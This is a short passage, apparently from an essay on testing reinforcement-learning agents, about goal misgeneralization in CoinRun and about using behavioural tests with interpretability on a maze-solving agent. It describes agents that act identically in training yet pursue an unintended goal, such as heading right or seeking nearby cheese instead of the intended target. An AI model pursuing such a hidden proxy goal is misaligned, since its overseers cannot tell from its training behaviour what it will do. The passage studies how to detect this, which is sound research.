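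This is a good reason to record actions as well as results, but it doesn't remove the limit on prediction. Coin-seeking and right-seeking agents may press the same buttons at every step of the CoinRun training levels, so no analysis of those runs can provide a suitable B, but moving the coin does. Cherep and colleagues recommend controlled changes to the environment for this reason, although someone still has to think of a change that would reveal the difference.

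Some researchers regard interpretability as complementary to behavioural tests, because the tests reveal a pattern and inspection explains how the system produces it. Mini and colleagues followed that order in their study of a maze-solving agent. Over thousands of runs, they found that the agent was more strongly attracted to cheese that was nearby, which gave them a reason to look for the channels in its network that tracked the cheese.
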